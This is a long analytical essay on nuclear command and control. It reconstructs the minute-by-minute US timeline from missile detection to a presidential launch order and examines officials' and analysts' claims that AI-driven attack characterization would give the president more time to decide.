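# Does faster machine assessment of a missile attack give leaders more time to decide on nuclear use?

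## From missile launch to presidential order, minute by minute

In nuclear strategy, early warning means detecting an attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States began building missile-warning radars in the late 1950s, later added infrared satellites, and connected both to command posts and, through them, to the president. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, officers must work out what is coming, judge whether it is an attack, reach the president and explain the choices. The president may then order the launch of American missiles before the incoming warheads land.

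US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, and some analysts argue that artificial intelligence could ease this pressure by interpreting sensor data faster, leaving the president more time to deliberate. Officials call the gain "decision space", which can mean more minutes, more options or better information. Testing whether AI would add minutes requires knowing how the half hour is spent now, who acts at each point, and how reliable the published timings are.

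### The steps and who takes them

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack and carry the president's orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that NC3 includes more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Three headquarters matter most in the first half hour. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado Springs, is responsible for warning of an attack on North America. STRATCOM is in Omaha. The National Military Command Center, in the Pentagon, would send out a launch order.

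*All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the fullest recent public account of the sequence. It draws on interviews with Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official. In its account, infrared satellites detect the large, hot plume from a ballistic missile's engines almost at once, and ground stations process the signal and send it to all three headquarters.

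The next step is attack characterization, which means working out how many missiles there are, what type they are, where they came from and which targets they are heading toward. This depends on sensor fusion, the combining of data from satellites, radars and other sources into one picture. A faster computer would reduce latency, the delay between the arrival of data and a usable result. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a partly declassified STRATCOM rulebook from 2011 that divides the work into three parts. Detection picks a launch out of background noise such as aurora and solar glare. Discrimination separates launches that threaten the United States or its interests from those that do not. Notification sends the result to the command centers.

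The warning system normally confirms an infrared satellite's report of an attack with a second kind of sensor, usually radar. This practice is called dual phenomenology. Because the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, a fault or natural phenomenon that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, already treated the practice as long-established and critical to the system's design. Today radar confirmation comes mainly from five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts.

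The commander of NORAD makes the formal attack assessment, a human judgment of whether North America is under attack, given with a stated level of confidence. According to Hayes, STRATCOM can supply an assessment if the command that normally makes it cannot.

Officers reach and share that verdict in an assessment conference, a secure call in which commanders evaluate the warning and, if it holds up, bring in the president. In 1980 the call had three levels. Duty officers at four command posts first held a "missile display conference" to look at the data. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president, but Hart and Goldwater reported that none had ever been convened as of October 1980. The names have since changed, but Kehler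 described to Knight-Boyle a similar process that works "from the bottom up". He added that in a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the duty general at the Pentagon would probably bring in the president immediately.

The Pentagon center calls the White House Military Office, which finds the president and sets up the secure connection. Meanwhile, aides would hurry the president to a bunker, an aircraft or a motorcade with communications equipment. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the president on the strike options. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would advise the president if asked and reachable. Once the discussion turns to nuclear options, the call becomes a formal "decision conference" run by the duty general.

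### The president's choice and the order

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no one else has to approve the order. The National Security Council adopted this rule of sole authority in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in a 2024 report to Congress. The secretary of defense might confirm that an order came from the president, but an officer in the Pentagon center could do that instead (Congressional Research Service, 2024). If the president dies or cannot act, authority passes down a fixed line of succession (see also Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016).

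A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of ready-made strike options. The president may pick one, ask for something else, or wait. To give an order, the president proves his identity with a code printed on a card. The Pentagon center then converts the chosen option into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and broadcasts it. Launch crews compare codes in the message with codes in their safes, enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and key turns by any two crews are enough to launch. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

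The time pressure applies to one option, launch under attack, which means launching missiles after an attack is detected and before the incoming warheads arrive. Steinbruner (1984), in *Launch under Attack*, saw pressure to adopt it as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, complained that definitions varied from author to author and that Steinbruner equated the term with "launch on warning". War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* calls "launch on warning" the more accurate label, because no sensor can detect whether the warheads on an incoming missile are armed.

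### How long each step takes

A missile's flight time limits how long leaders have to decide before it lands. Hart and Goldwater put the flight of a Soviet intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put the flight of a Russian one at less than 30 minutes. A fair working range is 25 to 30 minutes.

A submarine close to the coast can leave far less time. Hart and Goldwater said only that its missiles would arrive sooner than intercontinental ones and could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. A more exact figure comes from a weak source, *A doomsday timeline* (2017), a Defense and Freedom blog post that reproduces a timetable from an older book. In that timetable, four or five submarine warheads explode about 480 kilometers above North America seven minutes after launch, to damage communications. The first warnings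 arrive at minute two, which leaves five minutes to decide on a launch and order it. The seven minutes is the time until the explosions in space, not the flight time to a silo or a city.

Published time estimates for the early steps are short and vary in quality. Annie Jacobsen's 2024 book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* follows a single North Korean missile aimed at Washington. Satellites detect it within three seconds and the president hears of it after three minutes, according to the summary in New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch*. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives a warning operator less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alert, but that figure comes from a fictional vignette built from open sources.

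Radar confirmation comes later because a ground radar can't detect the missile until it is within range. Knight-Boyle says radar first detects an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch point. The first radar network gave about 15 minutes' notice, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research center in Washington. On a 30-minute flight, that network would have detected the missile about halfway through.

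Knight-Boyle doesn't say how long the conference, finding the president or the briefing would each take, possibly because, by Kehler's account, officers would compress these steps to fit the emergency. She says a president could hear of a possible attack just minutes after launch and might order a strike before the radars had reported. So the briefing could end well before minute ten if it relies on satellite data alone, or well after minute ten if everyone waits for radar data.

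The figures are firmer for the steps after the president's decision. The Pentagon center could transmit an order within one minute of receiving it, by Knight-Boyle's account, and land-based missiles could launch as little as two minutes after their crews receive it. Submarines would take longer, about 15 minutes in her account and 12 in Brown and Lewis's.

These steps were once much slower. In a June 1971 study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas counted four minutes to format and transmit the launch command and another 11 for crews to decode it, verify it and start the launch. The company called the 11 minutes the most surprising delay of all. These figures come from extracts posted to an online forum thread, *Plotting out WWIII*. People and procedure took up nearly all of this time, since the signal itself takes almost no time to send.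 The chapter *Command, Control, and Communications* in the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report written for Congress, notes that a launch message of only 20 bits would allow more than a million different orders. A teletype link of the period, at 300 bits per second, would carry those 20 bits in under a tenth of a second.

Nuclear explosions overhead could still destroy a missile that has just left its silo. A declassified 1975 report from the RAND research institute, described by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until Minuteman missiles reached high altitude. Falcone and colleagues use a launch sequence of at least five minutes.

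| Step | Who acts | Published time | Source and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight of an intercontinental missile | Attacker | About 30 min, or somewhat less | Hart and Goldwater; Brown and Lewis |
| Submarine missile from close range | Attacker | About 7 min to first bursts in space | Defense and Freedom; weak and dated |
| Satellite detection | Space Force | Seconds; first warning by 2 min | New Politics; Defense and Freedom |
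| First evaluation and report | Warning operators | Under 2 min | Falcone and colleagues; fictional vignette |
| Radar detection | Radar crews | About 10 min after launch | Knight-Boyle |
| Attack assessment and conference | NORAD, STRATCOM, Pentagon center | No separate figure; president notified at 3 min in one scenario | New Politics, on Jacobsen's book |
| Reaching and briefing the president | Pentagon center, White House Military Office, STRATCOM commander | No separate figure | Knight-Boyle describes the steps only |
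| Decision | President | Whatever remains | See the formula below |
| Transmitting the order | Pentagon center | 1 min (4 min in 1971) | Knight-Boyle; McDonnell Douglas |
| Firing land-based missiles | Launch crews | 2 min after receipt (11 min in 1971) | Knight-Boyle; McDonnell Douglas |
| Decision to high altitude, land-based missiles | Pentagon center, launch crews | About 7 min, overlapping the two rows above | National Security Archive; 1975 figure |
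| Firing submarine missiles | Submarine crews | 12 to 15 min | Brown and Lewis; Knight-Boyle |

### The decision window

The decision window is the time between the president being briefed and the last moment at which a launch order could still take effect before impact. It is a remainder:

**decision window = flight time − time from launch to the end of the briefing − time to transmit and execute the order**

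If the flight takes 30 minutes, the briefing ends at minute 8 on satellite data alone, and the order takes 3 minutes to transmit and execute, the president has 19 minutes to decide. If the officers wait for radar and the briefing ends at minute 17, the president has 10 minutes. Allowing 7 minutes after the order instead of 3, so that the retaliatory missiles can reach high altitude, reduces this to 6 minutes. If the flight is also shortened to 25 minutes, 1 minute remains. The two briefing times are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result depends on them. The other figures are within the published ranges.

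The middle term of the formula is a point in time, and the steps before it partly overlap. Officers can open a conference while the radars are still searching, and aides can wake the president during the conference. Shortening one step therefore helps only if the next step was waiting for it. The binding constraint is the step or rule that sets the length of the window, and speeding up anything else does not lengthen the window.

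### Why estimates of the president's share differ

Published figures run from two minutes to nearly thirty, and much of that spread comes from authors timing different intervals.

The longest estimates start from a flight time of 30 minutes. Brown and Lewis subtract 2 minutes of launch time for land-based missiles, or 12 for submarines, which leaves 28 or 18 minutes. Falcone and colleagues subtract 5 minutes, which leaves 25. The president would have only part of this time to decide, because it also has to cover detection, assessment and notification. For the president's decision alone, Brown and Lewis quote a figure of "at most twelve minutes" from a 2012 report by Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

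Other estimates count from when the president is notified. Knight-Boyle reports an expert estimate of less than ten minutes, including the briefing. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and well-known critic of the system, said the president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles (The Japan Times, 2017). In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), he warned that the procedure could push presidents into retaliating in haste.

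Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives the lowest estimate, "at best 2-3 minutes" for the president to weigh the options in a Russian attack with a flight time of about 30 minutes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2016), introducing a timeline by Lewis and Dave Schmerler, explained that this is what remains after subtracting the time needed to detect the attack, verify it, alert the president and get U.S. missiles airborne.

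Some figures are for a different kind of attack. In Jacobsen's scenario, the president has six minutes, but the attack is a single missile headed for the capital. Ronald Reagan also wrote of six minutes in his memoirs, but didn't explain how he arrived at the figure. The range in War on the Rocks, "somewhere between zero and 20 minutes", covers almost every case.

Lewis and Blair still disagree once the intervals are matched. Both describe a large Russian attack with about half an hour of flight, and both give an upper limit on the president's time, but one limit is three minutes and the other is ten. Counting the briefing as part of that time could explain some of the gap. The rest must come from different assumptions about how long assessment, conferences and launch preparations take, which are the steps with the poorest public evidence.

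Knight-Boyle's own numbers show the same difficulty. With a 30-minute flight and three minutes to transmit and execute, the last useful order goes out at minute 27. A president who hears of the attack at minute 5 would then have 22 minutes, more than twice her estimate. The two figures are consistent only if notification usually comes much later, if planners allow time for missiles to climb clear, or if an earlier submarine strike threatens the command system. Her wording gives some support to the last explanation, since she measures the time until "the ability to respond at all was at risk".

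A more basic objection is that the formula describes the wrong process. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reject the usual picture of a single sequence from warning to launch. They argue that the president and advisers go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, that launching is never the default, and that many plausible crises would allow hours or days. The formula therefore applies only when a large attack is on its way and the president wants to keep the option of firing land-based missiles before it lands. Leaders would have the least time in that case, and saving a few minutes would matter most.

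### What remains secret or out of date

Several of the step timings date from 1971 and 1975, before today's communications, and the 1980 conference ladder has changed at least in name. Hayes's rulebook dates from 2011, and he says a newer one may have replaced it. The Office of Technology Assessment left some supporting analysis out of its public 1981 report for security reasons and prepared a classified annex. Chambers and colleagues, writing for Congress in 2019, describe windows of "a limited number of minutes" but give no timetable.

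The most useful numbers probably exist. The 2011 rulebook lists ten measures of missile-warning performance, but censors blacked out all ten before releasing the document. Hayes believes they include the delay between a sensor's signal and the report, the time needed to get confirmation from two different types of sensor (dual phenomenology), and the time left before impact.

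## The argument and its five premises

The claim that AI would give the president more time developed gradually. By 2018 the head of STRATCOM was endorsing AI for nuclear command and control, but he had not publicly promised that it would add minutes. Talk of leaders' "decision space" came later. The most explicit version, which describes a missile in flight and a gain measured in minutes, comes from an outside analyst.

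### What officials have said

In April 2018, General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, gave the interview reported in Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3*. He had just sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the requirements for the next generation of NC3. He said AI could "play an important part" in it, but people had to stay at the critical points because there could be no mistakes. He also said that when he receives a missile alert, he first asks whether it is valid, including whether the radars and satellites are working and whether the launch is real. The published account contains no suggestion that AI would speed up these checks.

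His successor, Admiral Charles Richard, also discussed AI in the context of building better systems. The news site ExecutiveGov reported that he listed AI, digital engineering and simulation among the technologies that a modernization effort called NC3 Next would use more widely.

General Anthony Cotton, who took command in December 2022, said much more. In August 2024 he told reporters that AI could help people analyze large amounts of surveillance and intelligence data, according to The Washington Times (2024). That October he told a conference of defense intelligence technologists in Omaha that AI would bring "better informed and more timely decisions" and that his command was developing decision aids for "complex, time-sensitive scenarios" (Cotton, 2024, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). Much of the speech was about more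 ordinary obstacles, such as incompatible data formats, manual data entry and slow approval of new systems. He also called for research into the unexpected behavior of AI models and their indirect effects on nuclear decisions.

Cotton gave his only figures the following month, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript of CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), he imagined the president asking him for a military option. Today he might have to promise an answer in "a couple of hours", and he would rather promise one in "a couple of minutes". This large saving would come from preparing options faster, not from identifying incoming missiles faster. An intercontinental missile would land long before two hours were up, so Cotton must have had a slower crisis in mind, in which the president wants something that planners have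 not already prepared. He said AI could "shave a lot of time" off handling surveillance products and tracking the status of his own forces.

Robert Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, spoke on a panel at the same event, and his remarks suggest why a slower crisis might be the better example. He called a massive Russian attack with little or no warning the least likely scenario, though the United States still has to deter it, and thought nuclear use was more likely to grow out of a regional conflict. He was also more guarded about the technology. Before accepting it, he would want to know which part of the command system needs AI, what the AI should be kept from doing, and how its builders would prove that commanders could rely on it.

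In March 2025 Major General Ty Neuman, who directed planning at Air Force Global Strike Command, told an Air Force conference that speed was "probably the most critical thing" AI could offer NC3 (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). His example concerned sending a launch order rather than assessing an attack. AI could choose the fastest and most secure route for the order when some communications links may be compromised, a choice he thought no human operator could make. This would save very little time if the network were intact, since Knight-Boyle already puts transmission at under a minute. In a damaged network, the choice of route could determine whether the order arrives.

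That same month, Cotton gave the Senate Armed Services Committee his posture statement, a commander's annual written report to Congress. It contains both halves of the argument. Cotton wrote that NC3 modernization as a whole would "expand Presidential decision space". Two pages later, under a heading on cybersecurity and AI, he wrote that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He did not say that this use of AI would expand decision space. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, did so in his posture statement of March 2026, writing that the command uses AI "to expand decision space for senior leaders".

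None of these officials said how many minutes faster characterization would save, so nobody outside the government can check their claim against an official figure. Secrecy may explain the omission, since censors blacked out every performance measure in the 2011 warning rulebook.

### The analysts' version

The idea that machines could give leaders more time appeared earlier outside government. In a 2019 paper, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green wrote mainly about the dangers of autonomous systems for nuclear stability, but said that such systems, used properly, could also make nuclear operations more reliable and give decision-makers more time in a crisis.

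Sarah Mineiro, a space-policy consultant and former congressional staff member, has made the fullest public case. On the November 2024 panel with Kehler, she proposed giving the president "a couple more minutes" while a computer recognized patterns, spotted anomalies and processed the incoming data. Her figure is the closest thing to a published estimate of the time gained, but she mentioned it in passing and gave no calculation.

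She developed the case two months later in a formal debate, transcribed in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). The motion was that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems. Mineiro supported it with the sole exception that no machine should have authority to release nuclear weapons. She used a federal statute's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This includes far more than chatbots or even neural networks.

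Her case had three parts. The first was that AI is already present throughout NC3. Engineers use it to design the chips, and missile-warning systems use it to process signals and images and present the results in a form operators can use. She presented this as fact, to show that the real choice is how much further to extend its use.

The second part of the argument is about time. An intercontinental missile leaves about 25 to 30 minutes for a response, "with very little flex". Decisions about nuclear use concern the survival of humanity, so the people making them deserve every available second. Computers are better than people at finding patterns in very large amounts of data, so they should process the sensor data, characterize the attack and work out the flight paths. This would free time for the human who has to think about the consequences of a counterstrike.

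Her third point was that AI could improve the modeling, war games and exercises that planners and crews use to prepare. She noted that the government already spends heavily on supercomputers to simulate the effects of nuclear weapons.

In the exchanges that followed, Mineiro narrowed her position. She said AI belongs mostly at the start of the sequence, in planning, identification and characterization, and becomes less suitable as the decision to strike back approaches. She did not expect it to help write the response, whereas Cotton's only example of time saved was the preparation of options. The most prominent official and the most explicit analyst on this side of the question therefore expect the time savings to come from different steps.

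She also conceded that the training data are limited, because nobody has fought a nuclear war of the kind the system is built for. She had no easy answer when asked about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, in people who are uncertain and short of time. She told the moderator that if an AI system had contributed to an error, investigators could not always trace who was responsible. Her opponent in the debate, Scharre, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called buying time "an admirable goal" but denied that AI was reliable enough to pursue it here.

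Her first point makes the second harder to assess. If missile-warning systems already use AI to process their signals, today's timings already include part of the benefit. Only further improvement could lengthen the president's decision window, and she did not say how large that improvement might be.

### Why this is not a case for automatic launch

Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* starts from the same worry but makes a different proposal, which is to automate the response. It uses the term "attack-time compression" to describe how hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI are shrinking the time in which American leaders could detect a launch, choose a response and send the order. The existing command system may then be too slow for the president to make a considered decision. "Dead Hand" is the usual name for a system that the Soviet Union reportedly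 built to retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

Mineiro and the officials reject an automated response. Cotton told the CSIS audience that critics had misread his October speech as a call for AI to make the nuclear decision. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, speaking on the same panel as Neuman, said that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapons. Advocates of faster warning want machines to take over other work so that there is more time for deliberation, whereas an automated response would remove deliberation from the final minutes altogether.

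Cotton's promise of human control also applies before the president gives an order. In his 2025 statement, he wrote that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Attack assessment plainly informs that decision. If STRATCOM keeps the promise, a computer can give the assessing officer a finished picture sooner, but the officer still has to examine it, question it and reach a verdict. This safeguard therefore limits how much automation can shorten the assessment.

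### The meanings of "decision space"

Most people who hear that AI will expand the president's decision space would probably take that to mean more time, and officials sometimes do mean time. Cotton's 2025 statement divides NC3 into systems that detect, decide and direct. He wrote that the "decide" systems give the president, advisers and commanders "sufficient time to consider options". Correll replaced that wording with "decision space" in the corresponding sentence of the 2026 statement.

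Even in Cotton's statement, the time comes from the systems on the ground, in the air and in space that support the president's deliberations, not from faster sensors. He placed the radars and satellites, along with attack assessment, under "detect". Elsewhere he listed expanded decision space, improved missile warning and better national conferencing as separate products of modernization.

Correll also used "decision space" for communications and for theater nuclear weapons, which are intended for regional wars. For a theater weapon, the phrase has to mean options, because the weapon can give the president another choice but can't slow a missile already flying toward the United States. Cotton's description of the planned nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines fits this reading, since he said it would add a low-yield weapon at sea, with more flexibility than the existing force has. For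 communications, the phrase could mean several things, including a call that connects sooner, a president who can still reach the forces after an attack, or advisers who are all looking at the same information.

One widely available report linked the phrase to AI before that link appears in the official record. In *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Cotton said in his October speech that AI could give leaders more "decision space". STRATCOM's published transcript does not contain those words. It has "decision advantage" four times, and the magazine quotes one of those passages in its next sentence, so the reporter most likely substituted one stock phrase for the other. The transcript may be missing the phrase, since it has other errors, such as rendering the Pentagon's VAULTIS data framework as "Voltus". Still,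 on the current record, the October speech is poor evidence that Cotton was promising the president more time.

The two phrases also imply different uses of speed. An advantage is relative to an opponent, and Cotton spoke of keeping an edge over adversaries by "enabling faster and better decisions". A commander who gets a finished assessment two minutes early can decide two minutes sooner, which may be what a fast conventional battle requires. But if the gain is used that way, the president has no more time to think than before. Deliberation increases only if everyone involved keeps the decision at its original time and uses the extra minutes to think. In their public remarks, the officials referred to both uses of speed without distinguishing them.

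Correll's sentence about AI could therefore be true even if the technology never saved the president a minute, since clearer displays or a wider set of options would be enough. His claim is easier to defend than Mineiro's but harder to test, because she names the process that would speed up and the person who would get the time.

### The five premises

Mineiro's argument can be made stronger than she had time to make it in an eight-minute speech. If the missile attack is large and the president wants to keep the option of launching under attack, the case for faster machine characterization depends on five premises.

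1. Machines can shorten attack characterization by an amount that matters.
2. Characterization, more than the later steps, limits the time to deliberate.
3. The faster verdict is as trustworthy as the slower one.
4. The saved minutes reach the president and improve the decision.
5. The launch deadline is fixed, so any extra time has to be found before it.

The first four premises together support the conclusion that faster characterization would give the president more useful time. The fifth supports the further conclusion that speeding up the steps before the decision is the way to get that time. Officials and analysts often treat the two conclusions as one, but someone could accept the first and still think there are better ways to relieve the pressure on a president.

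Whether a given amount of extra time matters depends on how much the president already has. If a computer ended the briefing one minute sooner, the decision window would grow by about 5 percent, from 19 minutes to 20, in the most generous of the earlier examples and double, from one minute to two, in the harshest. A small time saving therefore doesn't defeat the argument by itself. But the saving can't exceed the time characterization takes now, and if that is already only seconds, there is little to gain. AI might then still be worth having for a more accurate picture in the same number of minutes.

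Even if software does shorten one step, the president also gains no time when the next step is waiting for something else. Suppose software finishes interpreting the satellite data at minute 1 instead of minute 2, but the officers cannot complete their briefing until radar has confirmed the attack. The briefing ends no earlier than before. Here radar confirmation causes the delay, but in another attack it could be the conference call or the search for the president. Proponents could then drop the claim about characterization and apply the technology to whichever step is holding up the rest. Modernized conferencing, which Cotton asked Congress to fund, might lengthen the decision window more than a faster computer would, and it need not involve AI.

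Officers who doubt a machine's assessment will check it, as Hyten's first question on receiving an alert implies, and the checking may take as long as the machine saved. Passing on a mistaken assessment unchecked is worse, because the president then has longer to consider an attack that isn't happening, or one that is larger or smaller than the screen shows. A faster but less reliable system could still be useful for raising a provisional alarm, prompting officers to open the conference and aides to start moving the president, with the formal assessment delayed until better evidence arrived. This would save time without requiring anyone to rely on the first assessment, though officers and aides would soon lose patience with frequent false alarms.

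Several people between the warning center and the president could each use up a spare minute. The NORAD commander might take longer over the assessment, or the STRATCOM commander might explain more strike options. Either could be a good use of the time. A commander who spends an extra minute looking for signs of a false alarm may protect the country better than a president who spends it listening to a longer briefing. But that would be an argument for giving commanders more time, and it would need its own evidence. Even if the president gets the extra minutes, they have to improve the decision, and they would help little if the president spent them on the way to a bunker.

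The deadline, which looks like the most secure of the five premises, depends on policy as well as physics. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a House committee in March 2017 that the criteria for launching on warning "basically are driven by physics", the Federation of American Scientists reported, and Mineiro's "very little flex" expresses the same idea. Physics sets the flight time, but the deadline also reflects a choice to try to fire the land-based missiles before they can be destroyed. In his own statement, Cotton calls the submarines the most survivable part of the force. If a president could safely wait and rely on them, changing the launch policy might add far more time than any computer. Faster characterization would still help a president who kept the option of launching under attack, but it would be one remedy among several and perhaps a minor one.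 If an adversary's weapons arrived sooner, the minutes saved might only replace those lost.

Several of the proponents' claims do not depend on the half-hour timeline. Cotton's staff could use AI to prepare options during a crisis that lasts for days, and Mineiro's war games would take place in peacetime. These uses still require software that people have good reason to trust, but they don't depend on characterization being slow or the launch deadline being fixed. If Kehler is right about which crises are likely, these are the uses a president is more likely to encounter.

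## How much characterization time can a computer save?

For an attack by ordinary ballistic missiles, a faster computer would probably save less than a minute. Part of the characterization time is spent waiting for sensors to collect the information, because the missile is under cloud, still accelerating or below the radars' horizon. A faster computer shortens only the remaining time, when computers or people are processing data that have already arrived.

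Hruby and Miller's paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), attributes the gain in time to detecting, analyzing and comparing infrared and radar signals faster. Detecting takes up most of the time these steps require, and it is mostly waiting, while analyzing and comparing are processing.

### What the sensors have to wait for

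The exact performance of US warning sensors is secret, but textbook rocket figures and simple geometry show roughly how long each wait lasts.

The first delay is the time a missile takes to come into view. An infrared satellite looks for the heat of the plume against the background of the Earth, and thick cloud blocks most of that heat. A solid-fuel missile accelerating upward at 12 meters per second squared takes about 20 seconds to climb 3 kilometers, above low cloud, and about 40 seconds to reach 10 kilometers, above most high cloud. A heavy liquid-fuel missile accelerating half as fast needs about 30 and 60 seconds. In clear weather the satellite may see the plume almost at once, so the three-second detection in Jacobsen's scenario is possible but not dependable. Software can't recover light blocked by cloud, but a more sensitive detector might pick up the plume through thin cloud, and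 a second satellite at another angle might find a gap.

The satellite then needs several looks, because one bright spot could be a fire or a glint of sunlight. The Government Accountability Office's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes how a new generation of low-orbit satellites will do this. An onboard processor picks possible missiles out of the raw images and links successive detections into a two-dimensional track, which records the object's position, motion and brightness. A single satellite measures direction but not distance, so a ground system has to combine views from several satellites to produce a three-dimensional track.

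How long this takes depends mainly on how often the sensor looks at the same place. The Defense Support Program satellites, which the United States began launching in 1970, swept their sensors across the Earth about once every ten seconds, so three looks took at least 20 seconds. A sensor that takes one image a second needs two seconds for three looks. The Space Force retired the last two of the old satellites in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). This wait has therefore already shrunk, mainly because sensors improved.

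While a missile's engines are burning, even a good track doesn't show where it will land. An intercontinental missile burns for roughly three to five minutes, with modern solid-fuel types at the short end. On a flight of 10,000 kilometers, each extra meter per second near the end of the burn carries the warhead about 6 kilometers farther. A last stage accelerating at 50 meters per second every second therefore moves the impact point by about 300 kilometers each second. If the engine stopped ten seconds early, the warhead would fall about 2,400 kilometers short, roughly the distance from Washington to Denver. The early track shows the direction of flight, which may be enough for officers to suspect an attack on North America. Software that recognizes the type of missile can also estimate when its engines will stop. But only the attacker knows the planned cutoff, and a missile with several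 warheads may go on releasing them toward separate targets for minutes after the burn ends.

Radar confirmation takes longest because the curve of the Earth hides a distant missile from a radar on the ground. If a missile is 200 kilometers up when its engines burn out, a radar can see it at that point only from within about 1,600 kilometers. Once the missile reaches 1,000 kilometers, a radar can see it from about 3,400 kilometers away. Russia's missile fields are well over 1,600 kilometers from the American and British warning radars, so a missile has to coast upward for some minutes before one of them can detect it. This fits Knight-Boyle's figure of about ten minutes after launch.

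Neither an algorithm nor better hardware can make a radar at a given site detect objects beyond the horizon. In December 2025 the Space Force accepted a new radar in Alaska that is designed to tell warheads from other objects. According to the U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025), the radar shortens reaction time and makes interceptors more precise. It could do both by sorting objects faster once they are in view.

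Satellites that can track a missile after burnout don't have to wait for it to rise above the horizon, as ground radar does. Tracking is easier from a lower orbit, because an object looks about 1,300 times brighter from 1,000 kilometers away than from the 36,000 kilometers at which traditional warning satellites orbit. Hruby and Miller suggest that different types of space sensor might together provide the two independent confirmations for hypersonic missiles, without ground radar. If that also worked for ballistic missiles, the second confirmation could come minutes earlier, which is more time than any processor could save.

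### What computers already do

Much of the processing is already automatic. Saltini and colleagues, who inferred parts of their account from open sources, write that US warning software classifies detections and raises an alert when the data pass preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signal or a ballistic path. When the sensors detect a launch, the software immediately calculates each weapon's trajectory, likely impact point and time until arrival. It also compares the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. Human analysts then verify the results.

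The radars work in a similar way. Hruby and Miller describe them as semi-automatic, with computers that must distinguish types of vehicle quickly and calculate launch and impact points, while trained crews set priorities and make a final check that the result is valid. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives much the same description five years later, with systems detecting and tracking possible launches semi-automatically and people interpreting what they find. Once the engines have stopped, a warhead's path depends almost entirely on gravity, and computers have been able to calculate such paths quickly for decades.

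Saltini and colleagues also describe a stricter form of dual phenomenology than Knight-Boyle does. They say the US system issues an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Faster satellite processing can help only if Knight-Boyle's more flexible account is right or if the second sensor is faster than a ground radar.

### What machine learning would add

Machine-learning programs find patterns in examples instead of following rules written by engineers. The best-documented machine-learning project in US missile warning tries to reject false tracks. According to a Space Force article, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), the service's personnel monitor more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and deal with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The project's algorithms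 examine dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, they removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event.

The 80 percent figure is more useful than the ratio, because the published totals are hard to reconcile. A ratio of 1,200 to 1 among 6,500 monthly events would leave about five real ones a month. Yet the head of US Space Command told the Senate that its sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches in 2025, or about 500 a month (Whiting (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*). Wars in the Middle East and Ukraine raised the number of launches, but probably not a hundredfold, so the two offices must be counting different things.

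Even that figure measures operators' workload rather than the time saved in characterizing an attack. At 6,500 events a month, operators see a new one about every seven minutes on average. If nearly all are false, removing 80 percent of the false ones would stretch the interval to about half an hour. Operators would be less tired and less used to dismissing alarms, and they might notice a real launch sooner. But in a large attack, dozens of bright plumes would appear within minutes, and a few false tracks would add little to the time needed to recognize it.

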